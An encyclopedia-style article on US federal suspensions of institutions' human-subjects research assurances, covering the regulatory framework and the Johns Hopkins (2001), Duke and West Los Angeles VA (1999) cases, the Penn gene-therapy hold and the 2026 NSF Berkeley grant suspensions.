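# Institution-wide federal suspensions of research after participant deaths

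## How the federal government can stop an institution's research on people

In the United States, a university or hospital that wants federal money for research on people must first give the government a written promise, called an assurance, to follow a shared set of rules protecting participants. If regulators withdraw their approval of the assurance, nearly all federally funded research on people at that institution has to stop, including studies with no known faults. Federal regulators did this at Duke University's medical center in 1999 over faulty review procedures, and at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 after a healthy volunteer died. In 2023 they imposed a similar stop on the New York State Psychiatric Institute after a participant's suicide. Such institution-wide measures are unusual, since most penalties in research apply to a single study or researcher.

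### The review board and the assurance

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually inside the institution, that must approve a study on people before it starts and keep reviewing it while it runs. The current federal rules, published in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, require a board to have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and one must have no other tie to the institution. The board can vote on a study only when more than half its members attend, including a nonscientist. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept the risks as low as sound design permits, that the remaining risks are reasonable given what participants and science stand to gain, that participants are chosen fairly, and that the researchers will obtain informed consent. The board reviews most riskier studies again at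 least once a year. A dean or hospital president may veto a study the board has approved but may not go ahead with one it has rejected.

An institution sets up and staffs the committee that judges its own research, and the federal government supervises that committee. In the 1990s the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), a small unit in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), did this. Its main tool was the assurance, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). Puglisi, then the OPRR official in charge of human subject protections, described the arrangement to Congress in *Testimony on Suspension of Medical Research* (1999). An institution committed itself to ethical principles, the HHS regulations and adequate procedures of its own, and OPRR measured its conduct against that text when something went wrong. Institutions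 with a large volume of research could hold a multiple project assurance (MPA), which covered all their studies. In 1999 OPRR had about 430 MPAs on file, covering some 730 institutions in the United States and Canada. The present-day form is the Federalwide Assurance (FWA).

Under section 46.103 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a federal department may support research on people only at an institution that has given an assurance, a promise to follow the federal rules for such research. Section 46.122 bars departments from spending money on research that does not meet those rules. The rules began at HHS, and in 1991 more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted their core, now known as the Common Rule. The other departments must accept an assurance that HHS has approved for federal-wide use, so an institution does not have to file a separate one with each funder.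 But an institution that loses that approval loses access to funding from all of them, unless another department approves a separate assurance.

Purely private research needs no assurance, though much of it falls under the separate rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But as Puglisi told Congress, most institutions with an MPA in 1999 had volunteered to apply the HHS rules to all their research on people, regardless of who paid for it.

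OPRR sat inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research it policed, and the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes years of argument over this arrangement. Three papers written for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a presidential advisory body, contained the objections that OPRR answered to the NIH official who ran the funding of outside research and that it had little leverage over NIH's own scientists. In June 1999 a committee convened by the NIH director recommended moving the office up to the level of the health secretary, who agreed the next month. Its successor, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), opened in June 2000 in the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Health, according to *VA Research* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Within half a year OHRP had found studies in NIH's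 own program out of compliance with the federal rules, which is at least consistent with what advocates of the move had hoped for.

### From complaint to restart

An investigation usually begins with a complaint or with a report from the institution itself. Institutions must promptly report unexpected problems that put people at risk, serious or continuing breaches of the rules, and any decision by an IRB to suspend a study. Participants, relatives, research staff and officials can complain, anonymously if they like. Very few reports or complaints lead to a case. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, OHRP received 183 incident reports and 47 complaints and had three cases open, according to its compliance division's *DCO Activity Data*.

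HHS set out the later steps in its January 2024 procedures. OHRP staff first check that they have jurisdiction. If they decide to investigate, they write to the institution, describing the suspected breach and asking it to look into the matter, reply in writing by a set date and hand over the relevant records. In the same letter, they ask for a corrective action plan in case the institution finds that it broke the rules. OHRP can also call in outside experts, interview staff and board members, and visit the site. The office and the institution then correspond until the office thinks it knows enough. OHRP may order research to stop before the institution has had a chance to reply only in rare cases, when the allegations suggest that participants are in danger.

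OHRP ends the investigation with a determination letter, which it later posts on its website. If it has found breaches, it can require only that the institution correct them. It can also restrict the institution's assurance, even halting all HHS-supported research on people until the institution meets OHRP's terms.

When the government stops an institution's research, recruitment ends, but people who have already enrolled may continue in a study and keep receiving treatment if that is in their best interests. Under the 2024 procedures, the investigator, the IRB, a responsible official of the institution and the study's sponsor decide whether it is. This is a weakness, because most of these people work for the institution that the regulator has just faulted, but a small federal office probably could not review hundreds of patients individually in the days after an order.

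An institution can resume its research once it has made corrections that the regulator accepts. OHRP's *Compliance Oversight Procedures for Evaluating Institutions* (2009), the rules in force before 2024, gives examples such as having the IRB re-review studies it never properly approved, building a database to catch overdue reviews, and training investigators and board members. If the plan falls short, OHRP can demand more. Once satisfied, it lifts or loosens the restriction for some or all studies, and may require that someone monitor them. An institution that disputes the findings can ask the director of OHRP to reconsider. HHS sets no standard length for this process, and the time it takes varies widely.

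### What the law allows

No version of section 46.103 explicitly gives an official the power to suspend an assurance. The text in force during the Duke and Johns Hopkins cases is preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assuring compliance with this policy* (2005). Its paragraph (e) lets the head of a department approve or disapprove an assurance, limit how long it lasts, or "otherwise condition or restrict approval." OPRR and OHRP treated suspension as one use of that power. Paragraph (c) of the revised rule, which most institutions have had to follow since January 2019, keeps the power to limit, condition or restrict an assurance but no longer mentions approving or disapproving one.

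Under a separate power in Section 46.123, a department head may order federal support suspended or terminated for any project at an institution that has "materially failed to comply" with the rules, and may count the failure against the institution when it next applies for money. To stop a whole university's research this way, an official would have to act on each grant separately, whereas a change to the assurance affects all of them at once.

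The change in the rule may explain a change in OHRP's list of penalties. In 2009 the office distinguished restriction from suspension. A restriction could range from requiring quarterly reports to halting one named project. A suspension removed approval of the assurance, and all federally supported research under it had to stop until OHRP reinstated it. The 2024 procedures don't list suspension separately, and a restriction can now serve the same purpose. The old suspension automatically covered research funded by any federal department that relied on the assurance, while a restriction under the new procedures normally applies to research that HHS conducts or supports and extends to other departments' studies only "in rare circumstances."

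Whether an action is called a restriction or a suspension hardly matters to the people in a laboratory. A restriction that stops every study affects them much as a suspension would, while one that adds a quarterly report does not, so the severity of each case depends on how much research had to stop. OHRP cannot impose a harsher penalty on its own. It can recommend debarment, which excludes an institution from federal funding government-wide, but other HHS officials make that decision.

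Under section 46.113, an IRB can also stop research by suspending its approval of a study that breaks the board's conditions or has led to unexpected serious harm. It must promptly tell the investigator, the institution and the government why. This happens inside the institution and normally concerns one study. It is a sign that local oversight is working, whereas the regulator suspends an institution's assurance when it no longer trusts that oversight.

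In the full form of the sanction, the federal regulator of research on people halts the federally funded studies that an institution's assurance covers because the institution has failed to protect participants or to run the system that should protect them. The halt lasts until the regulator accepts the institution's corrections. Several well-known halts match this description only partly.

### The hold on Pennsylvania's gene therapy institute

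Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare inherited liver disorder, died on September 17, 1999, in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Institute for Human Gene Therapy, which ran the trial, put it on hold at once, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*. The pause was voluntary, so no outside authority had set the terms for ending it.

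FDA inspectors examined the trial from the end of November to January 19, 2000. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000), they listed 18 possible violations, including enrolling at least one ineligible patient, poorly documenting consent forms, and failing to report monkey deaths in earlier tests until after Gelsinger had died. Two days after the inspection ended, the FDA (2000) wrote to the institute and placed all eight of its gene therapy applications on clinical hold, an order that forbids a sponsor to start or continue trials of a product.

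The inspection had concerned one application, but the FDA reasoned that such poor oversight raised "substantial concerns" about the institute's other trials, and that their participants might face a significant and unreasonable risk, which is the legal ground for a hold under the agency's regulations. To get the hold lifted, the institute had to submit a full monitoring plan, with a chart listing each responsible person and their duties. It also had to review every study and either certify that the investigators had followed the rules or report any violations and how it had corrected them.

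This looks much like a suspension. The agency found a broken system behind one death, presumed that the same system endangered people in other studies, stopped them all and asked for organizational repairs. But the legal basis is different. The FDA has no system of assurances, as GAO noted. Its authority covers the drug, device or biological product being tested, so it can stop a trial funded entirely by a company, which the loss of an assurance would not necessarily do. It cannot use a clinical hold to stop a university's psychology experiments or surveys. The order named eight applications from one institute and did not affect the rest of Pennsylvania's research on people. OPRR had opened its own investigation a few days earlier, according to Halim in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*, but the FDA stopped the trials.

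The hold was still in force a year later. *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2001) reported that the university planned to abandon six of the eight trials and had asked to restart two. The provost, Robert Barchi, said that the scientific rationale for many of them had passed. Only five of the eight studies were active when the order came, so the FDA may have stopped less research than the total suggests. Still, a long hold can permanently end a study even when nobody has found fault with it.

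### Two stops at once in West Los Angeles

The halt at the veterans' hospital in West Los Angeles came after six years of correspondence, which Puglisi recounted to Congress. No death or injury prompted it. In 1993 OPRR heard that consent procedures for schizophrenia research there were deficient. It found consent forms that did not fully describe how researchers would change or withdraw patients' medication, the foreseeable risks, or the alternatives. In 1994 it demanded corrections and extra safeguards for psychiatric studies, including an IRB member who could represent the patients' point of view and a data and safety monitoring board, a panel that monitors studies while they run. OPRR also restricted the hospital's assurance by requiring quarterly progress reports.

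A site visit in January 1995 revealed further faults in the IRB's work, and the restriction stayed in place. The hospital sent no reports in 1997. In 1998 OPRR read the minutes of nine IRB meetings held that spring and summer and found that the IRB had approved research without a valid quorum at seven of them. In November 1998, four years after asking for the monitoring board, OPRR received the hospital's manual, which stated that procedures for the board "have not been finalized yet."

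On March 22, 1999, OPRR deactivated the assurance. It ordered the hospital system to stop enrolling people in HHS-supported research, except in extraordinary cases where OPRR had verified that joining a study was in the person's best interests. Research with earlier participants could continue where that served their interests. New research could restart only under closer supervision, with either OPRR reviewing each study and its consent form or the IRB of a collaborating institution taking over the oversight.

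The same day, Kenneth Kizer, the senior health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which owns the hospital, also ordered it to stop its research. He gave it until Friday and called its efforts to improve "wholly unsatisfactory," the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. VA officials said they had no evidence that the lax oversight had hurt anyone and described the stop as preemptive. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Financial and Administrative Controls in the Research Program* (2000) attributes his order to the loss of the assurance. But the order was much broader than OPRR's because it also covered laboratory and animal research, which did not fall under the assurance for research on people.

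Rayl's *Research Suspended at Los Angeles VA Center* reported a hospital spokeswoman's early estimate of about 1,200 halted protocols at West Los Angeles. Rayl's later *Research Slowly Resuming at L.A. VA Center* gives a count of 674, made up of 322 laboratory and animal studies and 352 studies on people. By then the hospital had permission to resume all the laboratory and animal studies and more than 300 of the studies on people. The laboratory and animal studies, nearly half of the later count, were outside the assurance that OPRR had withdrawn. The hospital's owner had halted them, so the full count overstates how much research the loss of the assurance stopped.

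Researchers there felt that the punishment was out of proportion. George Sachs, who headed a laboratory at the hospital, told The Scientist's *Researchers, Officials Dealing With VA Problems in LA* that he and his colleagues felt blamed for "probably an administrative oversight." A missing quorum is an administrative fault, but it also means that nobody had validly decided that the risks to patients were acceptable, and the hospital had been warned for years. GAO's auditors, however, called it "premature" of the VA to let the hospital resume reviewing proposed studies in April 1999, within a month of the stop, when it still lacked written guidelines and trained staff, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The medical center's chief of staff disputed that timeline.

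OPRR's action was a suspension in the full sense, and it shows that a long record of broken promises can be enough for a suspension, even without a death. Kizer's action was different because it was an owner closing down work on its own premises.

### The Berkeley grants

In April 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, suspended 18 grants worth nearly $21 million at the University of California, Berkeley. In a letter of April 13, NSF accused the lead researchers of failing to disclose money from abroad. The projects included studies of the skin color of poison frogs, gene editing in barley, and autonomous driving, according to WTOP, a Washington news station. The countries named were mostly allies such as Britain and Switzerland, and several researchers said they had received nothing from them. NSF declined to say what evidence it had.

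NSF's action resembled OPRR's in that a federal agency wrote to a university, alleged a failure by the institution, and stopped a batch of projects at once. But NSF did not claim that anyone in a study was at risk, and it left Berkeley's assurance in place. It used the ordinary powers of a funder, which every grant-making agency has in some form and which need not involve safety. NIH's *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions*, for instance, allows NIH to withhold the next installment of a grant because federal money has run short, the project has made poor progress, or the government's interests are better served elsewhere. A university can replace frozen grant money from another source and continue the work, but if it has lost its assurance, it cannot use another federal grant to pay for the same research on people unless the department awarding that grant issues its own assurance.

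The two measures also differ in how they end. OHRP asks for a corrective action plan and offers to help write it. NSF told Berkeley that "opportunities to cure are not appropriate" because, in NSF's view, the university had ignored earlier concerns. Researchers have been collecting records with the university's lawyers in the hope of a reversal, but with no published list of required changes, they have to guess what would lead to one. Markita Landry, a chemist who lost the remainder of a $600,000 grant, told the reporters that the lack of any obvious logic had made even colleagues who still had their grants anxious. She and others had discussed reporting new funding to federal agencies as soon as it arrived, even when no application required it.

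## Johns Hopkins in 2001, where a death led inspectors to a failing review system

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, worked as a laboratory technician at the asthma and allergy center of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. In the spring of 2001 she volunteered for a study there and inhaled a chemical that severely damaged her lungs. She died on June 2. Seven weeks later OHRP suspended the assurance that covered the university's medical school, its hospitals and several affiliates, and about 2,400 studies had to stop.

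### The asthma study

Alkis Togias, an associate professor of medicine, ran the study with NIH money. According to Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's consumer magazine, the study aimed to learn how healthy lungs resist the airway narrowing that occurs in asthma. The team first screened volunteers by having them inhale rising doses of methacholine, which narrows the airways. The volunteers were then to inhale either hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals, or a salt solution for comparison. The team used hexamethonium to probe the lungs' defenses, and no volunteer stood to benefit from it medically.

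Doctors had once given hexamethonium by mouth and by vein for high blood pressure, but the FDA had never approved it for inhalation. Edward Miller, the dean and chief executive of Johns Hopkins Medicine, said in PBS's *Research Halt* that 20 volunteers at four institutions had received it in earlier lung studies. Togias's main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses was a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. After Roche's death, officials there disclosed that two of the study's volunteers had fallen ill, one seriously, and that the researchers had not reported the illnesses, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes*.

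The first volunteer at Hopkins inhaled hexamethonium on April 23, 2001. The FDA (2001), which inspected Togias's work in June, found that she had a persistent cough from April 25 to May 3. OHRP also reported shortness of breath and a decline in lung function. Togias did not tell the IRB. Hopkins explained in *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001) that he thought she had caught a respiratory illness going around campus. The team dosed another volunteer before the first one's symptoms had cleared. They had also added sodium bicarbonate to make the solution less acidic, without asking the IRB, and FDA inspectors could find no record of how much.

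Roche, the third volunteer, received her dose on May 4, the day after the first volunteer's cough ended, according to The New York Times (2001). California Healthline's *Asthma Research Death at Johns Hopkins Under Investigation* reports that two days later she had a fever, flu-like symptoms and inflammation in her right lung. Her lungs failed, and doctors at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center put her on a breathing machine but could not save her.

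Investigators must promptly report unexpected problems so that someone else can judge them. Togias had a plausible explanation for the cough, and a review board might have accepted it. But if the board had known that the first person to inhale an unapproved chemical had trouble breathing, it would have had a chance to stop the study before Roche inhaled it too.

Togias also had not filed an investigational new drug application, the request that researchers make to the FDA before they give people an unapproved drug. Hopkins said that he and the board had thought the application unnecessary because the study was basic physiology and did not test hexamethonium as a treatment. David Lepay, an FDA adviser, told Bren that the researchers should have consulted the agency, which would have reviewed the toxicity data and required a warning in the consent form.

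Lewis Becker, a professor of medicine, chaired the university's internal inquiry, according to *Hospital halts research after volunteer’s death* (2001). He was an awkward choice because OHRP's correspondence lists him as chairman of one of the medical school's own review boards, though not the one that had approved the asthma study. His committee called the consent form "inadequate" and concluded that the board should not have approved it, as *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* (2001) reported. The committee also found that the board had lacked adequate evidence that inhaled hexamethonium was safe, and that the experiment had most likely caused the death. A week after OHRP received these conclusions, Miller was more guarded, telling PBS that Hopkins was "not quite sure of the cause and effect" and that an external group would start its own review that Sunday.

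### OHRP's letter of July 19

Five OHRP staff, three expert consultants and an FDA representative visited Hopkins from July 16 to 18. They interviewed the chairs of its three boards, 21 board members and several researchers, including Togias. They read the files of more than 60 protocols and all available board minutes since 1998, and listened to recordings of two board meetings. On July 19 the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) sent Hopkins a letter with seven findings on the asthma study and 21 on how the institution reviewed research in general.

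OHRP's most serious charge about the asthma study was that the investigators and the Bayview board that approved it had not researched hexamethonium thoroughly enough. Neither had obtained published reports linking the chemical to lung damage, which could be found through a routine search of the medical database MEDLINE or in recent textbooks on lung pathology. The team had bought its hexamethonium from a chemical supplier, with a label that read "[f]or laboratory use only, not for drug, household, or other uses." The board did not know about the label until after Roche had entered the hospital. The team had also skipped a contamination test that the approved protocol required for each batch of solution.

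OHRP found many of the same faults across the institution. Federal rules allow one or more experienced board members to approve certain low-risk studies, and minor changes to approved studies, without a meeting. This is called expedited review. The board must review all other research at a convened meeting. The table compares OHRP's findings on the asthma study with its findings on the three boards.

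| | The asthma study | The institution's research in general |
|---|---|---|
| Review at a meeting | The Bayview board never reviewed the study at a convened meeting | The boards did not individually present or discuss most protocols at a convened meeting |
| Information | The board did not ask for animal data on inhaled hexamethonium | The boards approved some studies with minimal information on recruitment or privacy |
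| Changes | The team altered the solution and the inhaling equipment without approval | The boards routinely used expedited review for changes too large for it |
| Consent | The form called hexamethonium a "medication" and left out possible lung damage | Forms in multiple studies lacked required elements or disagreed with the protocol about risks |
| Reporting | The team did not promptly report the first volunteer's symptoms | The institution lacked adequate written procedures for reporting such problems |

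The missing discussion was the most serious of the general faults, since a riskier study may begin only after a properly assembled board votes to approve it. At Hopkins, small executive subcommittees examined the protocols, and OHRP concluded that this had replaced review by the full boards. The FDA (2001), in a separate inspection of the medical school's IRB that ended in September, also found that subcommittees with a minority of the members did the reviewing and that the full board then approved multiple studies in a block vote. This is good support for OHRP's finding, though not fully independent, since an FDA representative had taken part in OHRP's visit. Robert Nelson, an anesthesiologist and pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, said in *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* (2001) that the lack of initial review surprised him more than the use of hexamethonium,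 which had taken up most of the press coverage.

The boards also discussed almost none of the continuing studies individually at their yearly re-reviews, so they would probably miss again any problem they had missed in the initial review. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings, which dated back to October 2000. OHRP also found no evidence that the boards consistently made the special findings required for research on children, or that they made those required for research on prisoners.

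OHRP suspected that overwork caused many of these faults. The medical school had two boards, and in the office's experience a research program of that size needed more boards and more staff. OHRP also thought that the chairs and members did not know the federal rules in detail. In five passages of the July letter, it repeated advice it had sent the university on October 3, 2000. It had already told Hopkins, for example, that yearly reviews must be substantive, and that board members with a stake in a study should leave the room for the vote.

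The letter opens, however, by crediting the board chairs, members and staff with "a sincere commitment to the protection of human subjects" and thanking the staff for producing many records at very short notice. OHRP also found that investigators respected the review process. This praise makes the other findings more worrying. If the boards had been lazy or corrupt, Hopkins could have replaced a few people, but OHRP was describing conscientious people who could not do the job properly in the system the university had given them.

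### Trigger and ground

Roche's death brought the inspectors to Baltimore, but the condition of the review boards was the reason that justified stopping every study. Hopkins had already halted the asthma study in June, so by July nobody there was in danger from inhaled hexamethonium. Suspending all the other research could only protect people from other failures of review.

Ernest Prentice, an administrator at the University of Nebraska Medical Center and a consultant for OHRP, told PBS that an allegation about one study can lead to an evaluation of the institution's whole program. He had been on ten such visits, two of which had ended in a shutdown. He said Hopkins was suspended "not necessarily because of the unfortunate death" but because of the deficiencies in its program. OHRP's conditions for lifting the suspension are consistent with his account, since almost all of them concern the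 review system. Hopkins had to plan for convened boards to review every protocol that needed it, set up more boards with more chairs, and train board members, staff and investigators. The distinction is less sharp in OHRP's letter, where OHRP based the suspension on all its determinations, including the seven on the asthma study.

The distinction matters because a volunteer can die at a hospital where review works well. Suppose the investigator has searched the old literature, a convened board has debated what he found, and the consent form lists the known risks, yet the volunteer dies of a reaction nobody had seen before. That study should stop while someone finds out why, but the death gives no reason to think that people in the hospital's other trials are any worse protected than they were before. The federal rules require boards to keep risks reasonable, and even reasonable risks sometimes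 lead to deaths.

Once a participant has died, it is hard to judge whether the review was sound, because inspectors read the file knowing how the study ended. A literature search that seemed adequate before the death can look careless afterward. OHRP partly avoided this problem by reading dozens of files from other studies, whereas the FDA had extrapolated from a single application after Jesse Gelsinger's death at Pennsylvania. If the inspectors at Hopkins had found one careless investigator working under sound review boards, the sensible response would have been to act against him alone. The FDA did pursue Togias separately, and sent him a warning letter on March 31, 2003, according to *FDA says off-the-shelf should be on the record*.

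Suppose instead that Roche had recovered but the boards were as OHRP found them, with the same missing minutes and undiscussed protocols. The grounds for a suspension would have been as strong, because people in the other studies would have been just as poorly protected. OPRR had acted on such grounds in West Los Angeles without a known injury. At Hopkins, though, OHRP would probably never have found the problems. It had been corresponding with the university since October 2000, but it later conceded that neither Hopkins' policies nor its written report had revealed that most of the riskier studies were not getting a convened review. OHRP learned that only during a three-day site visit, which it made because Roche had died.

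The sanction therefore depends partly on luck. Prentice called overloaded and underfunded boards "a universal problem," and if he was right, other universities had similar faults but continued their research because nobody had died there. That would be unfair to Hopkins and a reason to inspect the other universities too, but not a reason to leave participants at Hopkins without proper review.

One popular account omits the grounds for the shutdown. In a 2023 book review, the blogger Scott Alexander dated the shutdown to 1998 and wrote that Gary Ellis, the head of OPRR, ordered it to look tough in front of Congress. *Astralcodexten IRB history error* corrects this. Ellis had left OPRR in June 2000, a year before Roche died, and Greg Koski was running OHRP when it suspended Hopkins. The error merges two periods of enforcement and makes the suspension look like a political gesture, when it followed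 a three-day inspection.

### Three days of suspension and a longer restriction

The suspension covered 2,400 experiments with about 15,000 patients and volunteers, and temporarily cost Hopkins some $300 million in federal funding for clinical research, PBS reported. OHRP's letter lists seven institutions, including the medical and nursing schools, two hospitals, and the Kennedy Krieger Institute, an affiliate. Some university divisions were outside the assurance and could continue their research, according to *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002). Hopkins also agreed to suspend studies that had no federal money but fell under the FDA's rules.

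The suspension ended on Sunday, July 22, when the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) reinstated the assurance in a letter, "effective immediately as of the date of this letter." *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* gives the end date as July 21, the day Hopkins submitted its corrective action plan. PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001) reported that a letter approving the restart had reached Hopkins on the morning of July 23.

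The suspension lasted three days, but much of the research stayed stopped for longer because OHRP restricted the assurance in the same letter that restored it. Low-risk studies could resume at once if a board had properly approved them by expedited review. Riskier studies could do so only if a board had approved them at a convened meeting within the past year and the minutes recorded an individual discussion and a vote. All other studies had to wait for a proper board review. PBS NewsHour described the released studies as non-invasive, such as surveys and blood samples, but riskier trials that met the conditions could also restart.

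For many trials Hopkins could not show this. In the first days of the dispute, Miller had dismissed many of OHRP's complaints as "bureaucratic," citing the time the boards took to type their minutes. Those minutes now determined which studies could reopen. In April 2002, *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'* (Bor, 2002) reported that the boards expected to clear the backlog by that summer.

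OHRP also required a list of every suspended project by August 10 and detailed monthly progress reports until further notice. Hopkins promised a third board at its main medical campus, bringing the total under the assurance to four, and training for all board members and staff. OHRP offered to send its own education staff to Baltimore as early as Monday, July 23.

The boards had begun re-reviewing studies on July 21, before the assurance was restored, and they met every weekday of the following week. The monthly reports soon showed how they had handled the rush. In a letter of October 3, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) acknowledged an extraordinary effort and praised the Bayview board, which had approved the asthma study, for the quality of its reviews. But the office found serious lapses at the medical school. On July 23 a board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist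 present, after its chair had remarked, "I wish we had an oncologist here." The same day, a board let an investigator who was not a member add a protocol to the end of the agenda. The board approved the study, although he seems to have been the only person who had read the documents.

At a meeting on July 24, a board member said that a consent form seemed inaccurate but was "not worth holding up the study to fix." On July 30 and 31, a board reviewed a hormone study and required no changes to its consent form, which left out several of the procedures participants would undergo, as well as risks such as an irregular heartbeat. The researchers revised the form after OHRP raised concerns in August.

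The blanket suspension seems to have caused some of this. When hundreds of studies are waiting and patients and colleagues are anxious to continue, a board has strong reasons to approve studies quickly, the habit the suspension was meant to break. OHRP was at least now able to notice. Before July it had not known that the boards were failing to discuss protocols, but by October it was reading what individual members had said about them.

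### Whether the stop was proportionate

Hopkins called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous," according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, and warned that it could threaten the lives of patients in its trials. The order contained the usual best-interests exception for people already enrolled, and on July 22 OHRP clarified that Hopkins could apply it to all the patients in a trial as a group, without asking permission. The risk was greater for sick people who had hoped to join a trial, because OHRP had to approve each exception for a new participant in advance and expected such requests to be rare. Even a short wait can matter a great deal to someone with a fast-moving cancer.

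Miller also cited the university's record, telling PBS that Hopkins had lost one healthy volunteer in more than a century of clinical trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because deaths of healthy volunteers are so rare that a poor review system can go a long time without one, and lesser injuries come to light only if investigators report them. The first volunteer in the asthma study was ill for eight days, and the review board heard nothing about it. The San Francisco researchers had also not reported that two volunteers got sick, and their study then became evidence that the chemical was safe. However, OHRP's letter does not identify anyone else injured by Hopkins' research. The office had shown that participants lacked a legally required protection, and it inferred that some of them might be in danger.

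Hopkins also disputed the central findings of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). It argued that the subcommittees' work before each meeting was a form of triage, which ensured that reviewers had identified and documented every issue by the time the board met. It added that one of the inspectors had seemed to favor the arrangement. OHRP replied in its letter of July 22 that it did not object to subcommittees as such, but that the inspectors had unanimously found that these ones preempted the boards' own review. Subcommittees can usefully sort out problems before a meeting, but OHRP had found protocols on which a subcommittee's concerns were still unresolved, and the minutes did not show that the full board had dealt with them. Bill Hall, a spokesman for the office, rejected the charge of bureaucracy, saying that this was "not a paper-pushing procedure" and was "about protecting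 people's lives."

Hopkins had a stronger complaint about how OHRP had treated it. The university had answered the letter of October 2000 on December 28, describing its review procedures, and had set up a second board. It then heard nothing for nearly seven months. Miller said he had assumed that Hopkins was in compliance. Elaine Freeman, the head of communications at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said in PR News' *Hopkins Death Triggers Institutional Crisis* that "no one saw that coming." OHRP replied that the matter had remained open until it answered in writing, which is true but does not excuse the delay. It also admitted that the December report appeared to show deficiencies in the yearly reviews. If these were serious enough to help justify a shutdown in July, the office should have followed up on them in the winter.

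OHRP could have given Hopkins a few days to produce a plan before it stopped any research. Maryland's two senators asked for something like this when they urged the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, to hold off until the university could explain itself. Hopkins wrote an acceptable plan in two days, but this does not prove that a short deadline would have been enough, because OHRP had already stopped its research. Much of the problem had remained after OHRP's advice of the previous October, which carried no such threat. A deadline backed by a credible threat of suspension might have worked as well and spared patients some disruption. It would have left a few more days in which people could join studies that no board had properly discussed, a modest risk after years of the same practice.

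Politics may also have sped up the reinstatement. Miller said that he had contacted Thompson directly and that a process for working with OHRP was in place by the next day. There is no sign that this led to lenient terms for Hopkins, though, since a full board still had to review the riskier studies.

Steven Belknap, a pharmacologist at the University of Illinois, doubted that such suspensions help participants. In Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation*, he said they would "simply shift research subjects to other sites," many of which had less qualified boards, and that regulators should look at the competence of investigators. The same article cites a Washington Post editorial that supported OHRP. Belknap's worry is reasonable for a long closure at an institution with good boards. It is less so for a stop of a few days at Hopkins, where board members may have been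 highly qualified but were not discussing most of the studies they approved. Closer attention to investigators might have caught Togias's mistakes, but it would not have changed how the boards reviewed studies.

In 2002, Miller had few regrets. He told Bor that nobody had appreciated how such a large shutdown would affect the institution and the patients in its studies. Some alumni had thought him arrogant, and one wrote that Hopkins should accept its punishment and be quiet. Koski, the director of OHRP, said that Miller's first reaction was perhaps not the most constructive, but that he had since "come to realize that there were serious problems." In November 2001, Miller had invited Koski to Hopkins to talk to the department chairmen about protecting participants.

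## Duke and other institutions suspended over faulty procedures

The Johns Hopkins suspension followed Ellen Roche's death, but in at least four other suspensions between 1998 and 2001, neither the regulator nor the institution knew of anyone whom the faulty oversight had hurt. One was at the veterans' hospital in West Los Angeles. Another was at Duke University Medical Center, where OPRR stopped enrollment in about 2,000 studies in May 1999. Gary Ellis, the head of OPRR, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Suspends Clinical Research at Duke* (1999) that there was no evidence of physical injury. He called the suspension a preventive response to Duke's "systematic failure" to oversee its research.

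### Five months of warnings

On December 15 and 16, 1998, five OPRR staff members and four consultants visited Duke. OPRR called the visit random, which was unusual because it made most of its visits for a specific cause. The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) gives a chronology based on OPRR's letters. The visitors met officials, members of Duke's review board and 15 federally funded researchers. They also read more than 50 protocols and the minutes of eight board meetings. The board had made about 1,000 decisions at those meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times, or roughly 125 at each.

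On December 18, Michael Carome, acting chief of OPRR's compliance branch, sent Duke a list of 22 deficiencies and concerns. He thought the board might be "overburdened by the large volume of research" and recommended adding a second board, a full-time administrator and more staff. He also objected that the director and assistant director of Duke's grants office could vote on the board as alternates, which gave them an apparent conflict of interest. The grants office also ran the board, according to Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies*.

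OPRR imposed a limited sanction along with this list. It restricted Duke's assurance and asked for an audit of the board's records, a training plan for board members and quarterly reports. It also stopped enrollment in any study whose file lacked the federal grant application or did not match it. A mismatch can mean that the board approved a different experiment from the one the government is funding. Duke suspended enrollment in 11 projects and submitted its plan on February 1.

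OPRR replied three days later that the plan was incomplete. Duke had offered to review only the research plan in each grant application, but OPRR wanted the board to see the whole application. OPRR also wanted more from researchers than "a simple signed statement" that they would protect participants. Duke had not added a second board, more meetings or a co-chair to ease the board's workload. Duke sent further reports on March 1 and April 1.

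On May 10 Carome wrote that these were inadequate too. Duke had "defined" two boards but did not expect to recruit and train the new members until July or August. It had hired neither the administrator nor the extra staff, and its training plan seemed to offer "only minimal improvements." The board's minutes still fell short of federal requirements and did not show that the board had made the special findings required for research on children. OPRR could not tell from the April report whether the yearly reviews were substantive. Some consent forms included the words "you are giving up ownership of your DNA." Federal rules forbid exculpatory language, which makes people appear to sign away their legal rights. Carome suggested stating instead that researchers did not intend to share any commercial profits.

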